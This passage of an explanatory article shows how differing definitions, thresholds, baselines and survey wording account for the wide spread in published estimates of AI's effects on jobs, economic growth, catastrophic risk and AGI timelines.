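# How definitions drive the spread in estimates of AI's impact and risk

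## How far apart are estimates of AI's impact?

Most estimates of the impact of artificial intelligence (AI) concern how many jobs it will change or replace, how much it will add to economic growth, or how likely it is to cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Economists, AI researchers and professional forecasters produce these estimates, and newspapers and policymakers quote them, often without the conditions attached to them.

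*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) put 47% of US employment at high risk of automation. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016) put the US share at 9%. Forecasts of economic growth with AI range from a few hundredths of a percentage point extra per year to total growth of 30% a year. Individual experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe anywhere from below 0.01% to 99.9%.

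Some of the spread comes from disagreement about what AI will do, and some comes from researchers using the same words for different measurements. A reader who sees only the headline numbers cannot tell the two apart.

### Tasks, baselines and other terms

A task is one piece of work within a job. The research group Epoch AI uses the economist David Autor's definition, "a unit of work activity that produces output", with examples such as moving an object or performing a calculation. An occupation is a category of jobs, such as paralegal or acute care nurse. US studies usually take their lists of both from O\*NET, a database developed for the US Department of Labor. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) uses a version with 19,265 tasks for 1,016 occupations, or about 19 per occupation. One of a computer systems engineer's tasks is "Monitor system operation to detect potential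 problems", and a program that takes over this task leaves the engineer with the others.

Exposure is a score for how much AI could help with or perform a task or occupation. Eloundou and colleagues asked whether access to a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, would reduce the time a person needs for a task. If it halves the time a nurse spends writing up notes, that task counts as exposed, even though the nurse still has a job. Exposure is not a forecast of job loss, though headlines often treat it as one.

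The size of an estimated effect depends on the baseline, which is the situation without that effect. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, forecasters and the public, and the median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year. That is 0.5 percentage points above the 2.0% that government and private forecasters typically expect over the medium run, and 0.8 points above their long-run figure of 1.7%.

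The time horizon is the period or end date that an estimate covers. Karger and colleagues cite a projection from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, an economic modelling group, in which AI raises US output by 1.5% by 2035 and by 3.7% by 2075. Either number could appear in a headline about the projection.

Growth forecasts also differ in which measure they use: total factor productivity (TFP), labour productivity or gross domestic product (GDP). TFP is output per combined unit of labour and capital. If a bakery makes 102 loaves where it used to make 100, with the same bakers, hours and ovens, its TFP has risen by 2%. Labour productivity is output per hour of work, so it can also rise when the owner buys another oven. GDP is the total output of an economy, so it can also rise when more people work.

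P(doom) is the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes a catastrophe. "Doom" often means an existential catastrophe, which is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that it may also mean extinction alone or permanent disempowerment. The same work lists Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, at 10–20%, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists him at 50%. The two numbers alone don't show whether Hinton changed his mind or answered a different question.

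### The headline figures

Other studies of jobs give figures between 9% and 47%. A later OECD working paper found 14% of jobs highly automatable across 32 countries, according to IZA World of Labor's *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (2018). American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* (2019) cites a figure of 38% of US jobs by 2030 from the accounting firm PwC. The International Monetary Fund expects AI to affect almost 40% of jobs worldwide, as Walsh reports in *A new look at the economics of AI*. The studies' conclusions also vary. Of the 28 widely cited studies reviewed in TechEquity's *AI & Jobs*, 13 predict or already find significant displacement, 13 leave the question open, and two conclude that new jobs make up for the losses.

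Growth estimates that look alike can differ widely because of their units. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) puts the gain in total factor productivity at no more than 0.66% in total over ten years. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) gives a median of 0.68 percentage points per year, about ten times as much. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) found a similar spread in predictions for labour productivity, from 0.1 to about 1 percentage point a year.

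Some forecasts are much larger. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 forecasts, including one from the bank Goldman Sachs, one of 18% a year by the economists Korinek and Suh, and one of 30% from GATE, a model by Epoch AI researchers and others. Cunningham labels the column "Annual Excess Growth", but the 18% and the 30% are rates of total growth, with no baseline subtracted.

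A common reference point for catastrophic risk is a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the survey's result for one widely used question as a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, from 1,321 answers. A minority of very high answers pulls the mean up, so even the choice of average changes the reported estimate about threefold.

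Hadshar described a 2022 tournament that compared subject experts with superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions, mostly on short-term questions. In 2026 the tournament's organisers asked a panel of experts about a different event, the death of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results. Some are conditional forecasts, which assume either slow or rapid AI progress by 2030.

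| Source | Figure | Unit | Meaning of "affected" | Horizon | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | 47% of US employment | Whole occupations | Machines could do all the work | "Perhaps a decade or two" | Jobs as of 2010 |
| Arntz and colleagues | 9% of jobs, in the US and on average in 21 countries | Single jobs, by their tasks | Machines could do the job | As in Frey and Osborne | Jobs at the time of the data |
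| Eloundou and colleagues | 80% or 19% of US workers | Workers, by their tasks | AI could affect at least 10%, or at least 50%, of tasks | None | Present tasks |
| Acemoglu | At most 0.66% in total | TFP | Higher productivity | Ten years | Economy without AI |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68 points a year | TFP | Higher productivity | Ten years | Economy without AI |
| Goldman Sachs, in Cunningham | About 1.5 points a year | US labour productivity | Higher productivity | Ten years after wide adoption | Economy without AI |
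| Korinek and Suh, in Cunningham | About 18% a year | Total output | Growth under full automation | Full automation within 20 years | None subtracted |
| GATE, in Cunningham | 30% a year | World output | Growth at the model's default settings | By 2035 | None subtracted |
| Grace and colleagues | 5% | Probability, median | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | Only AI as cause |
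| Hadshar | 0.38% for superforecasters, 3% for experts | Probability, medians | Extinction | By 2100 | Only AI as cause |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 0.08% to 10% | Probability, medians | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2030 with slow progress, 2100 with rapid | Only AI as cause |
| Named individuals, in *The AI Risk Spectrum* | Below 0.01% to 99.9% | Probability | "Doom", variously understood | None stated | None stated |

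Only the rows for Acemoglu and for Aghion and Bunel match in all four columns on the right. Both estimates also use the same formula, and the tenfold gap between them comes from the inputs. One input is the share of tasks exposed to AI, so even this gap may partly reflect a difference in definitions.

### Measuring the gap

The simplest measure of spread is the larger estimate divided by the smaller. By this measure, the job estimates of 47% and 9% differ by a factor of 5.2, and the extinction estimates of 3% and 0.38% differ by a factor of almost eight. Subtraction makes the extinction estimates look much closer than the job estimates, because they are less than three percentage points apart while the job estimates are 38 points apart. But the extinction estimates still represent very different risks, about 1 in 33 and 1 in 260.

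Large ratios are easier to compare in powers of ten, or orders of magnitude. A ratio of 10 is one order of magnitude, a ratio of 100 is two, and in general the number of orders is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. A log scale is an axis on which 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100% are equally spaced. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) uses one to plot the answers of AI researchers beside those of 241 language models. On an ordinary axis, all the answers under 1% would be crowded together at the bottom.

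By this measure, the famous dispute about jobs is small, with estimates differing by a factor of about five, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. Acemoglu's roughly 0.07 points a year and GATE's 30% differ by a factor of about 430, or 2.6 orders. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert medians for the mildest and most severe cases differ by a factor of 125, though both come from the same panel. Among the individuals listed, the lowest estimate, from AI researcher Yann LeCun, and the highest, from computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, differ by a factor of about 10,000 or more.

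The ratio's worst weakness appears in the growth figures. If Acemoglu's 0.07 points come on top of a 2.0% baseline and feed straight into GDP, the economy grows by 2.07% a year, and 30% is about 14 times as much, not 430. Both ratios are correct, but 430 compares additions to growth and 14 compares growth itself. Ratios also mislead near certainty. A P(doom) of 99.9% is only twice one of 50%, but the chances of escaping doom differ by a factor of 500. The gap between extremes also tends to widen as more people are added to the list, so group medians are a better guide to where most experts stand than the distance between LeCun and Yampolskiy.

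### Where the spread comes from

Suppose a river floods a town of 10,000 people, and three reporters count how many people were affected. One counts the 40 who lost their homes for good, another the 500 who had water indoors, and the third the 6,000 who lost power. All three counts are correct, though the largest is 150 times the smallest. The disagreement is definitional, and it would disappear if all three reporters counted people with water indoors. Estimates of AI's impact can differ for the same reason. Using a single dataset, Eloundou and colleagues estimate that AI could affect 80% of US workers if a tenth of a worker's tasks is enough to count, but 19% if the threshold is half. That fourfold gap is not much smaller than the one between 47% and 9%, and it comes entirely from the choice of threshold.

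Even when people share a definition, their estimates may well vary with how they are asked. A questionnaire can leave a blank for a number, offer ranges to tick, or begin with vivid images of harm. Forecasters call the method of drawing out an answer elicitation. In the 2026 study of a public event at Harvard University, the audience answered a version of Grace and colleagues' question that had an added remark in brackets and ranges instead of a blank. The median answer fell in the 40–60% range, about ten times the 5% from the researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed. Wording and format cannot explain all of that difference, because the audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys.

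Two engineers might agree on the definition and fill in the same form, yet expect 200 and 2,000 people with water indoors next spring because only one of them trusts the levee. This disagreement is substantive, so rewording the question would not resolve it. The 2022 tournament is a likely example, since superforecasters and experts gave estimates for the same event by the same date that differed almost eightfold. Karger and colleagues found something similar for the economy, where experts disagreed more about how highly capable AI would affect growth and work than about how fast AI will advance.

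The effects of different definitions, ways of asking and beliefs roughly multiply. If definitions account for a factor of five, the way the question is asked for a factor of two, and beliefs for a factor of eight, the published estimates can end up 80 times apart. On a log scale, the three effects add. They can also work in opposite directions and cancel, so that people who disagree strongly publish nearly the same number, as Acemoglu (0.66) and Aghion and Bunel (0.68) did.

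## Does it matter whether one counts tasks, jobs or occupations?

Both the 47% and the 9% refer to jobs in the United States, and Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn built their 9% from the same automation scores that Frey and Osborne had used. Frey and Osborne gave everyone in an occupation the same score. Arntz and colleagues scored each job, meaning the position that one worker holds, so two bookkeepers with different duties could receive different scores. They attribute the gap between the two figures to this change, but later estimates and some simple arithmetic suggest that it explains only a small part of the gap.

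### How Frey and Osborne reached 47%

Frey and Osborne began with a workshop at Oxford University, where they gave machine learning researchers O\*NET's descriptions of occupations' tasks. They asked whether state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could perform those tasks, given enough data. They kept the answers for the 70 occupations the researchers felt highly confident about.

Frey and Osborne used a statistical model for the rest, as they explain in *Automation and the future of work* (2018). O\*NET rates all occupations on a common set of features, and they picked nine that relate to work machines do badly, such as manual dexterity, originality and social perceptiveness. They fitted the model to the 70 verdicts and used it to estimate the probability that machines could do all the work in each of 702 occupations, which covered 97% of the US workforce. They classed any occupation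 with a probability above 70% as high-risk. These occupations made up 47% of employment in 2010.

The model's ratings sometimes differed from the workshop's. The researchers had judged that machines could not replace waiters, but the model rated them as automatable because their work resembled that of other automatable occupations. Osborne and Frey count this as a success for the model because Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, opened in 2016. But one chain shows only that some restaurants can manage without waiters, which is a much weaker claim than that machines could do the work of all waiters.

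### How Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn reached 9%

Arntz and colleagues used PIAAC, an OECD survey in which adults report what they do at work. They assigned Frey and Osborne's scores to the American respondents by occupation. Because PIAAC records only broad occupational groups, each respondent matched several scores, and an iterative procedure gave the most weight to those that best fitted the respondent's job. They then used a regression to predict the score from the job's characteristics, and replaced each worker's original scores with the predicted one.

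Only 9% of American workers had a predicted score of 70% or more. When Arntz and colleagues applied the same equation to the other countries in their sample, the share ranged from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria.

The 70% cut-off makes the result sensitive to small changes in the scores. Take an occupation of 100 workers with an average score of 72%. If every worker gets the average, all 100 count as high-risk. Suppose instead that 40 of them do mostly routine work and score 85%, while the other 60 spend their days with clients and score about 63%. The average is still 72%, but the number of high-risk workers falls from 100 to 40 without any change in the technology.

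Scoring workers individually can also raise the number counted as high-risk. An occupation of 100 workers that averages 65% falls below the high-risk cutoff, so scoring it as a whole adds nobody to the count. If 40 of those workers score 80% and the other 60 score 55%, scoring them individually adds 40 people.

### How much of the gap the unit explains

Arntz and colleagues illustrate their argument with two occupations. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping and accounting clerks a score of 98%, yet only 24% of these clerks do their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact. Retail salespeople scored 92%, and only 4% of them work that way. Conversation and teamwork are hard to automate, so these figures are a good reason to doubt the scores, but they are weaker evidence that jobs within an occupation differ. If nearly all salespeople deal with other people, a better score for the whole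 occupation would capture that.

Osborne and Frey replied that variation within occupations "probably plays a minor role". A taxi driver or cashier does much the same work at one company as at another, and they found it hard to believe that truck drivers differ enough to explain such a large gap. They added that employers can simplify the work to suit the machine. Farm labourers in 1900 worked with different soils and weather, but nearly all of them in rich countries eventually adopted the tractor.

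A simple calculation supports their view of the size of the effect. Suppose that an occupation's score is the average of its workers' scores, and that workers above 70% count as high-risk. If the average is *m*%, the high-risk share is smallest when all high-risk workers score 100% and everyone else scores just under 70%. That minimum share is (*m* − 70) / 30, which is 73% for salespeople, who average 92%, and 93% for bookkeepers, who average 98%. Most jobs in both occupations therefore remain high-risk, however much they vary.

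The same formula applies to the country as a whole. For the high-risk share to fall from 47% to 9%, four out of five high-risk workers must drop below the cut-off, which is possible only if their occupations have average scores of about 76% or less. Most of Frey and Osborne's scores are further from the middle than that, because their model rated most occupations as either clearly automatable or clearly not. Variation within occupations cannot produce the 9% on its own, so the method must also have lowered the scores of whole occupations.

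The regression is probably why the scores moved towards the middle. Predictions from a regression usually vary less than the data behind them, because they leave out the variation that the equation cannot explain. This pulls high and low scores towards the average, even if every worker in an occupation does identical work. Arntz and colleagues' own comparison fits this explanation. When they gave the PIAAC respondents Frey and Osborne's scores directly, by occupation, most jobs again scored very high or very low, and the scores moved towards the middle only when they applied the regression.

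The choice of predictors matters too. Most of the predictors in Arntz and colleagues' equation describe tasks, but others include sex, education, income and firm size. Osborne and Frey objected that such an equation rates a female taxi driver with a PhD as safer from self-driving cars than a man who has driven a taxi for decades. PwC also used worker-level data but changed the predictors, and arrived at its 38% for the US. That is 4.2 times Arntz and colleagues' 9%, although both figures come from scoring individual jobs, while Frey and Osborne's 47% is only 1.2 times PwC's figure. If PwC's predictors are the better ones, the switch from occupations to jobs accounts for about 9 of the 38 percentage points between the original estimates of 47% and 9%, or roughly a quarter. PwC's figure could be too high, in which case the share would be larger.

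The later OECD study left out the demographic predictors and still arrived at only 14%, so these predictors are unlikely to be the main reason for the low figures. The 14% is an average across countries, ranging from 6% in Norway to 33% in Slovakia, so it is not directly comparable with a figure for the US alone. The study gave a further 32% of jobs a 50% to 70% probability of automation, and the median job a probability of 48%. With a cut-off of 50% instead of 70%, its headline figure would have been 46%. Frey and Osborne's figure would also have risen, but to no more than 66%, because only 19% of US employment fell in their middle band of 30% to 70%. The lower cut-off would therefore reduce the ratio between the two studies' figures from 3.4 to at most 1.4.

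Osborne and Frey proposed comparing the models by hiding some of the 70 workshop judgments and checking how well each model predicts them. Their model did better than the OECD's on this test. But the test only measures agreement with the people at the workshop, on occupations they found easy to judge, so a model can do well on it and still be wrong about what machines will be able to do.

### When AI can do most tasks but few whole jobs

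None of these headline figures is a share of tasks, which can differ greatly from a share of jobs. If AI could do 18 of the 19 tasks in every occupation, it could do about 95% of all tasks but could not do all the tasks in any occupation.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) measures performance task by task. It draws on over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 text-based tasks derived from O\*NET that language models can attempt. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, models will complete most of the text-based tasks at a minimally sufficient quality by 2030, with success rates of 88% to 97%.

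A job involves many tasks, so small failure rates add up. If a job consists of 19 tasks and failures are independent, a model that succeeds at 88% of tasks would complete the whole job without a failure 9% of the time, and a model that succeeds at 97% would do so 56% of the time. Real failures probably cluster on the same few difficult tasks, and a person can check the results or run the model again, so actual completion rates could be higher or lower. Still, a forecast that AI will succeed at nine tasks in ten is compatible with very different forecasts for jobs.

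### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

Whether one counts tasks or occupations should make no difference once AI can do everything, because an occupation has no work left when machines can do all its tasks. Yet in a large survey, AI researchers' forecasts for when machines could do all tasks and when they could do all occupations were 69 years apart.

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran the survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They invited around 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them, about 15%, took part. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and the organisers paid respondents to keep the response rate up. Most questions went to a random subset of respondents, but nearly all respondents answered some version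 of the questions about human extinction.

One group of 1,714 answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another 774 answers concerned "full automation of labor", which arrives when "all occupations are fully automatable". An occupation is fully automatable when machines can do it without help, at higher quality and lower cost than people. Both questions excluded work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption".

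The date when machines can do every task and the date when they can do every occupation should be close, and if they differ, the one for occupations should come first. An occupation is either a bundle of tasks or one large task, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The reverse is less certain, because some tasks may not belong to any occupation. The survey uses the two terms almost interchangeably when it describes machines that, for any occupation, "could be built to carry out the task".

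Half the respondents gave the number of years until the chance that the event had happened would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the probability that it would happen within set numbers of years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves and read off the year in which the average reached 50%. So 2047 and 2116 are not a median researcher's answers. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) went back to the raw answers, and those for the two events are also far apart.

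| Measure | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged curve reaches 10% | 2027 | 2037 |
| Averaged curve reaches 50% | 2047 | 2116 |
| Median answer, years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Median answer, years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Median answer, years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Median answer, chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |

The format of the question also shifted the dates. Respondents who gave years put a 50% chance of machines doing every task 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. But the gap between tasks and occupations appears in both formats. It also appeared in earlier surveys, where it was 75 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022.

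Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. They point out that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, but this can hardly be the whole explanation. To lower the chance within 20 years from 30% to 2%, disruption would have to prevent the event in more than nine out of ten cases where it would otherwise have happened.

They also note that the question about occupations came last in a series. Respondents first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable. Someone who has just thought about the hardest case may well give a later date than someone who reads "every task" without any examples.

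A 2024 preprint of the same title, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues, offers two more possibilities. One is that respondents may have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". The occupations they expected to be automatable last give this little support. Computer and mathematical work was the largest category, with 91 answers, followed by life, physical and social science with 77. Healthcare, which includes physical work such as surgery, came third, but no manual trade was in the top five.

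Respondents may instead have ignored the instruction and given a date for when employers will actually have replaced people. At least one expert review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), treats the question this way. It says the date for occupations requires "not just capability but also economic deployment", although the question's wording rules out deployment. If specialists misread the question, some respondents probably did too.

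On this evidence, the 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is better understood as an effect of describing nearly the same event in different words than as the time AI researchers expect to pass between automating the last task and the last occupation. Adamczewski pools both sets of answers into one estimate, with a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. This is sensible if respondents had the same event in mind, but if many of them were thinking of adoption when they read about occupations, 2073 mixes two different forecasts. Adamczewski also found that the date for tasks is far more widely reported, so readers of news coverage mostly see neither the pooled date of 2073 nor the 2116 date for occupations.

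AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and wrote in 2025 that the results were "coming soon". In April 2026 the review of AGI forecasting still treated the 2023 wave as the most recent large expert survey. That wave is now dated. Its respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, but AI found a proof of one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, after three years. The proof passed a computer check, which the Lean and Mathlib communities describe in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

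### What forecasters mean by AGI

More recent forecasts are usually about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. Forecasters define "matches" and "most" differently, or leave them vague.

The most detailed test comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers from April and May 2026. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human's cost. Because the test combines tasks and occupations, a system that outperformed these professionals on 95% of the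 tasks in every occupation but one would still fail if it managed only 80% in the last.

The panel's median date for AGI is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, but both dates assume that most panel members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that condition an 80% probability. An expert with the median answers therefore sees a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), and reaches 50% only some years later.

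Two founders of Google DeepMind give much earlier dates. Shane Legg provisionally put the probability of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). Legg defines Minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive things an ordinary person, rather than a top professional, can typically do. Demis Hassabis sets a far higher bar, requiring the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has proposed testing whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. Hassabis still expects AGI within two to three years, according to the Free Press Journal's *"It's Soon"* (October 2026).

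Surveys can use the same term for different tests. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, "high-level machine intelligence" covered every task. Müller and Bostrom (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, used it in a survey from 2012 and 2013 for machines that can carry out most human professions. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* limits a very similar term to cognitive tasks, and the median forecaster in its 2025 survey expected this by 2030, 17 years before the 2047 estimate from Grace and colleagues. The narrower definition explains only some of that difference, because the forecasters were different people and answered about two years later.

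Some forecasts concern just one occupation. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive. This is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI alone for its research than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. All the forecasters now expect it in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows progress.

| Forecast | What AI must be able to do | Compared with | Date |
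|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, tasks | Every task, physical ones included | Human workers, at lower cost | 50% by 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, occupations | Every occupation | Human workers, at lower cost | 50% by 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | 90th-percentile professional, at up to five times the cost | 2050, if before 2100 |
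| AI Futures Project | Every cognitive task | Humans | Median 2030 |
| Hassabis | The full range of human cognitive abilities | Humans, including great scientists | Two to three years from October 2026 |
| Legg | Cognitive tasks people can typically do | Ordinary people | 65% before 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI research | The best human researchers | 2027 |

Hassabis is a clear exception to the table's pattern of easier tests getting earlier dates. Part of the spread must come from differences in belief, and part from when people answered. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over 18 months and found that superforecasters had been much too slow and AI experts somewhat too slow. The panel answered about six months before Legg did, and views can shift in less time than that. Between mid-August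 and early November 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, went from giving a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 to expecting one in 2027.

Comparing the same people's answers to different questions is more informative. The panel's median expert expects AI to complete software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, with 80% success, by 2030. That is 20 years before the panel's date for AGI, and because the same people gave both dates, the gap cannot come from a difference between optimists and pessimists. The AGI test also covers other occupations and requires higher skill and the agreement of most panel members, which presumably explains most of the gap. No comparable pair of answers exists for Legg or Hassabis, so nobody can say how much they would still differ from the panel if they answered its question.

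When a prediction is not defined, people may still disagree about whether it was right after the outcome is known. The *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its nine predictions for the coming year with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that Benaich grades these predictions every year but has not defined this one. If AI matches ordinary people at cognitive work by the end of 2027 but still trails the best tenth of lawyers, the prediction will be correct by Legg's standard and wrong by the panel's.

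## What counts as being affected by AI?

Researchers who agree on whether to count tasks or jobs can still disagree about what makes one count as affected. For example, a chatbot might halve the time it takes a law firm's translator to draft a contract translation. It might save that much only after someone connects it to the firm's archive, which might cost more than the saved hours are worth. The translator might already use a chatbot every day, or the firm might have stopped employing translators. "Affected by AI" can describe any of these situations, so US figures range from 55% of tasks to about 0.2% of workers.

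### From possible use to lost jobs

The largest figures describe what AI could do. In 2023, Eloundou and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the tasks in O\*NET. By its ratings, a chatbot alone could halve the time for 13.5% of the tasks, and a chatbot with extra software or the ability to handle images could do so for another 41.4%. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi report both shares in *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026). They also had seven newer models rate the tasks, and these put only 12% to 24% in the second group.

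A task that AI could speed up may still not be worth giving to AI. *Workers' exposure to AI* (International Labour Organization, 2026) points out that exposure scores leave out wages, so they cannot show whether using AI would be profitable. Growth models require a figure for this, which has to come from other research. Firms' plans are a rough substitute. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 28.2% of US establishments expect to use AI within six months. They presumably think it is worth the money, but their answers don't show for which tasks.

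Figures on actual use depend on whose use they cover. The AI company Anthropic publishes data on what people do with its model Claude, and Mouchel and colleagues found recorded use for 7.6% of the tasks they could match to these data. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 53% of US employees use some form of AI at work at least a few times a year.

Being replaced by AI is the narrowest meaning of being affected by it. Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs from May 2023 to October 2026 that employers attributed to AI, Lichtenberg reports. That is about 0.16% of the roughly 131 million workers in the employment data that Mouchel and colleagues use. The count leaves out hiring freezes, vacancies that a company never advertises and teams that shrink as people leave. It also depends on what employers choose to announce. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas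 recorded 38,579 planned cuts blamed on AI in May 2026 and only 1,265 in October, a 97% drop that does not reflect a similar fall in AI's capabilities.

According to Lichtenberg's *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026), Goldman Sachs estimates that AI could displace one in 11 workers. That is more than 50 times the share laid off so far. Few firms report cutting jobs because of AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a Census Bureau survey from the winter of 2025–26, 66% of firms used AI to help with workers' tasks and 2% had reduced employment because of it. Both shares must refer to firms that use AI, because only 18% of all firms did.

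| Meaning of "affected" | US figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone could halve the time for a task | 13.5% of tasks | GPT-4's judgment in 2023 |
| AI could do so with extra software or image abilities | A further 41.4% of tasks, or 12–24% according to newer models | Much of the software does not exist yet |
| AI would be profitable to use | 28.2% of establishments plan to use it | Plans only, with no detail by task |
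| AI is in use | 7.6% of tasks, 25% of establishments or 53% of employees | Each figure has a different unit |
| AI has replaced a worker | 208,000 layoffs, about 0.16% of workers | Only layoffs that employers attribute to AI |

### The halving test

The Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* traces the vast majority of recent headline studies on AI and jobs to one set of scores by Eloundou and colleagues. Their rubric requires AI to at least halve the time a task takes at the same quality, meaning that whoever receives the work would not notice or care that AI had helped. Each task then goes into one of four classes. The examples here come from Mouchel and colleagues' 2026 version of the rubric.

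| Class | Would AI halve the time? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | No, or only with worse results | A repair that requires touch |
| E1 | Yes, with a chatbot alone | Cleaning up a spreadsheet |
| E2 | Yes, but only with software built on top of the chatbot | Suggesting live replies to a customer while pulling up the customer's account |
| E3 | Yes, but only with the ability to handle images | Extracting text from scanned documents |

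Eloundou and colleagues call the 50% threshold "somewhat arbitrary" and chose it partly because annotators find it easy to interpret. It can give a higher exposure score to a job in which AI saves less time. Suppose AI saves an accountant 40% of the time on every task, and saves a nurse 50% of the time on 20% of tasks. If all tasks take equally long, the accountant saves 40% of the working day and the nurse 10%. Yet the nurse's exposure is 20% and the accountant's is zero, because none of the accountant's tasks reach the threshold.

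*How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) keeps similar classes but changes the test, adapting the rubric to marginal productivity gains and allowing for tasks that AI affects only in part. British and American figures for "exposure" can therefore differ even if AI would save workers in both countries the same amount of time.

### How one dataset gives 3%, 19%, 49% and 80%

To score an occupation, Eloundou and colleagues add up its tasks. An E1 task counts in full and an E0 task not at all. Tasks in E2 and E3 count half, because somebody has to invest in further tools before a worker can benefit. With *w* for the weight on these tasks, the formula is:

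exposure = share of tasks in E1 + *w* × share of tasks in E2 or E3

In their main results, Eloundou and colleagues give a weight of 0.5 to tasks that a chatbot could help with only through software that nobody has built. They also give results for a weight of 0, which counts only what a chatbot can do alone, and for a weight of 1, which counts those tasks as if workers already had the software.

A job with 20 equally important tasks might have three in E1, eleven in E2 and six in E0. Its exposure is 15% if E2 tasks have a weight of 0, 42.5% if they have a weight of 0.5, and 70% if they have a weight of 1. Whether a person in this job counts as exposed depends on both the weight and the cut-off. At the usual weight of 0.5, the job is above a cut-off of 10% but below one of 50%.

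The study's figures of 80% and 19% of US workers also differ only in their cut-off, since both use a weight of 0.5. With the cut-off held at 50%, changing the weight to 0 lowers the share from 19% to 3%, and changing it to 1 raises the share to 49%. The highest of these four figures is about 27 times the lowest, even though all four use the same judgments about tasks.

The 19% are workers in jobs that score at least 50% when each E2 task counts as half a task. The common description of them as workers who could see AI affect at least half of their tasks is therefore also slightly wrong. If four-fifths of a job's tasks are in E2 and the rest in E0, the job scores 40% and falls outside the 19%, even though AI with the right software could speed up most of the work.

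### The weight that decides the count

Mouchel and colleagues tested how much this weight matters for GPT-4's ratings from 2023, which they call the benchmark, and for a new index of their own. For the new index, seven open-weight (downloadable) models from six developers rated 18,796 occupation-task pairs. The models used an updated rubric that describes an AI system that can browse the web and work in a person's email, calendar and documents, which the chatbots of early 2023 could not do.

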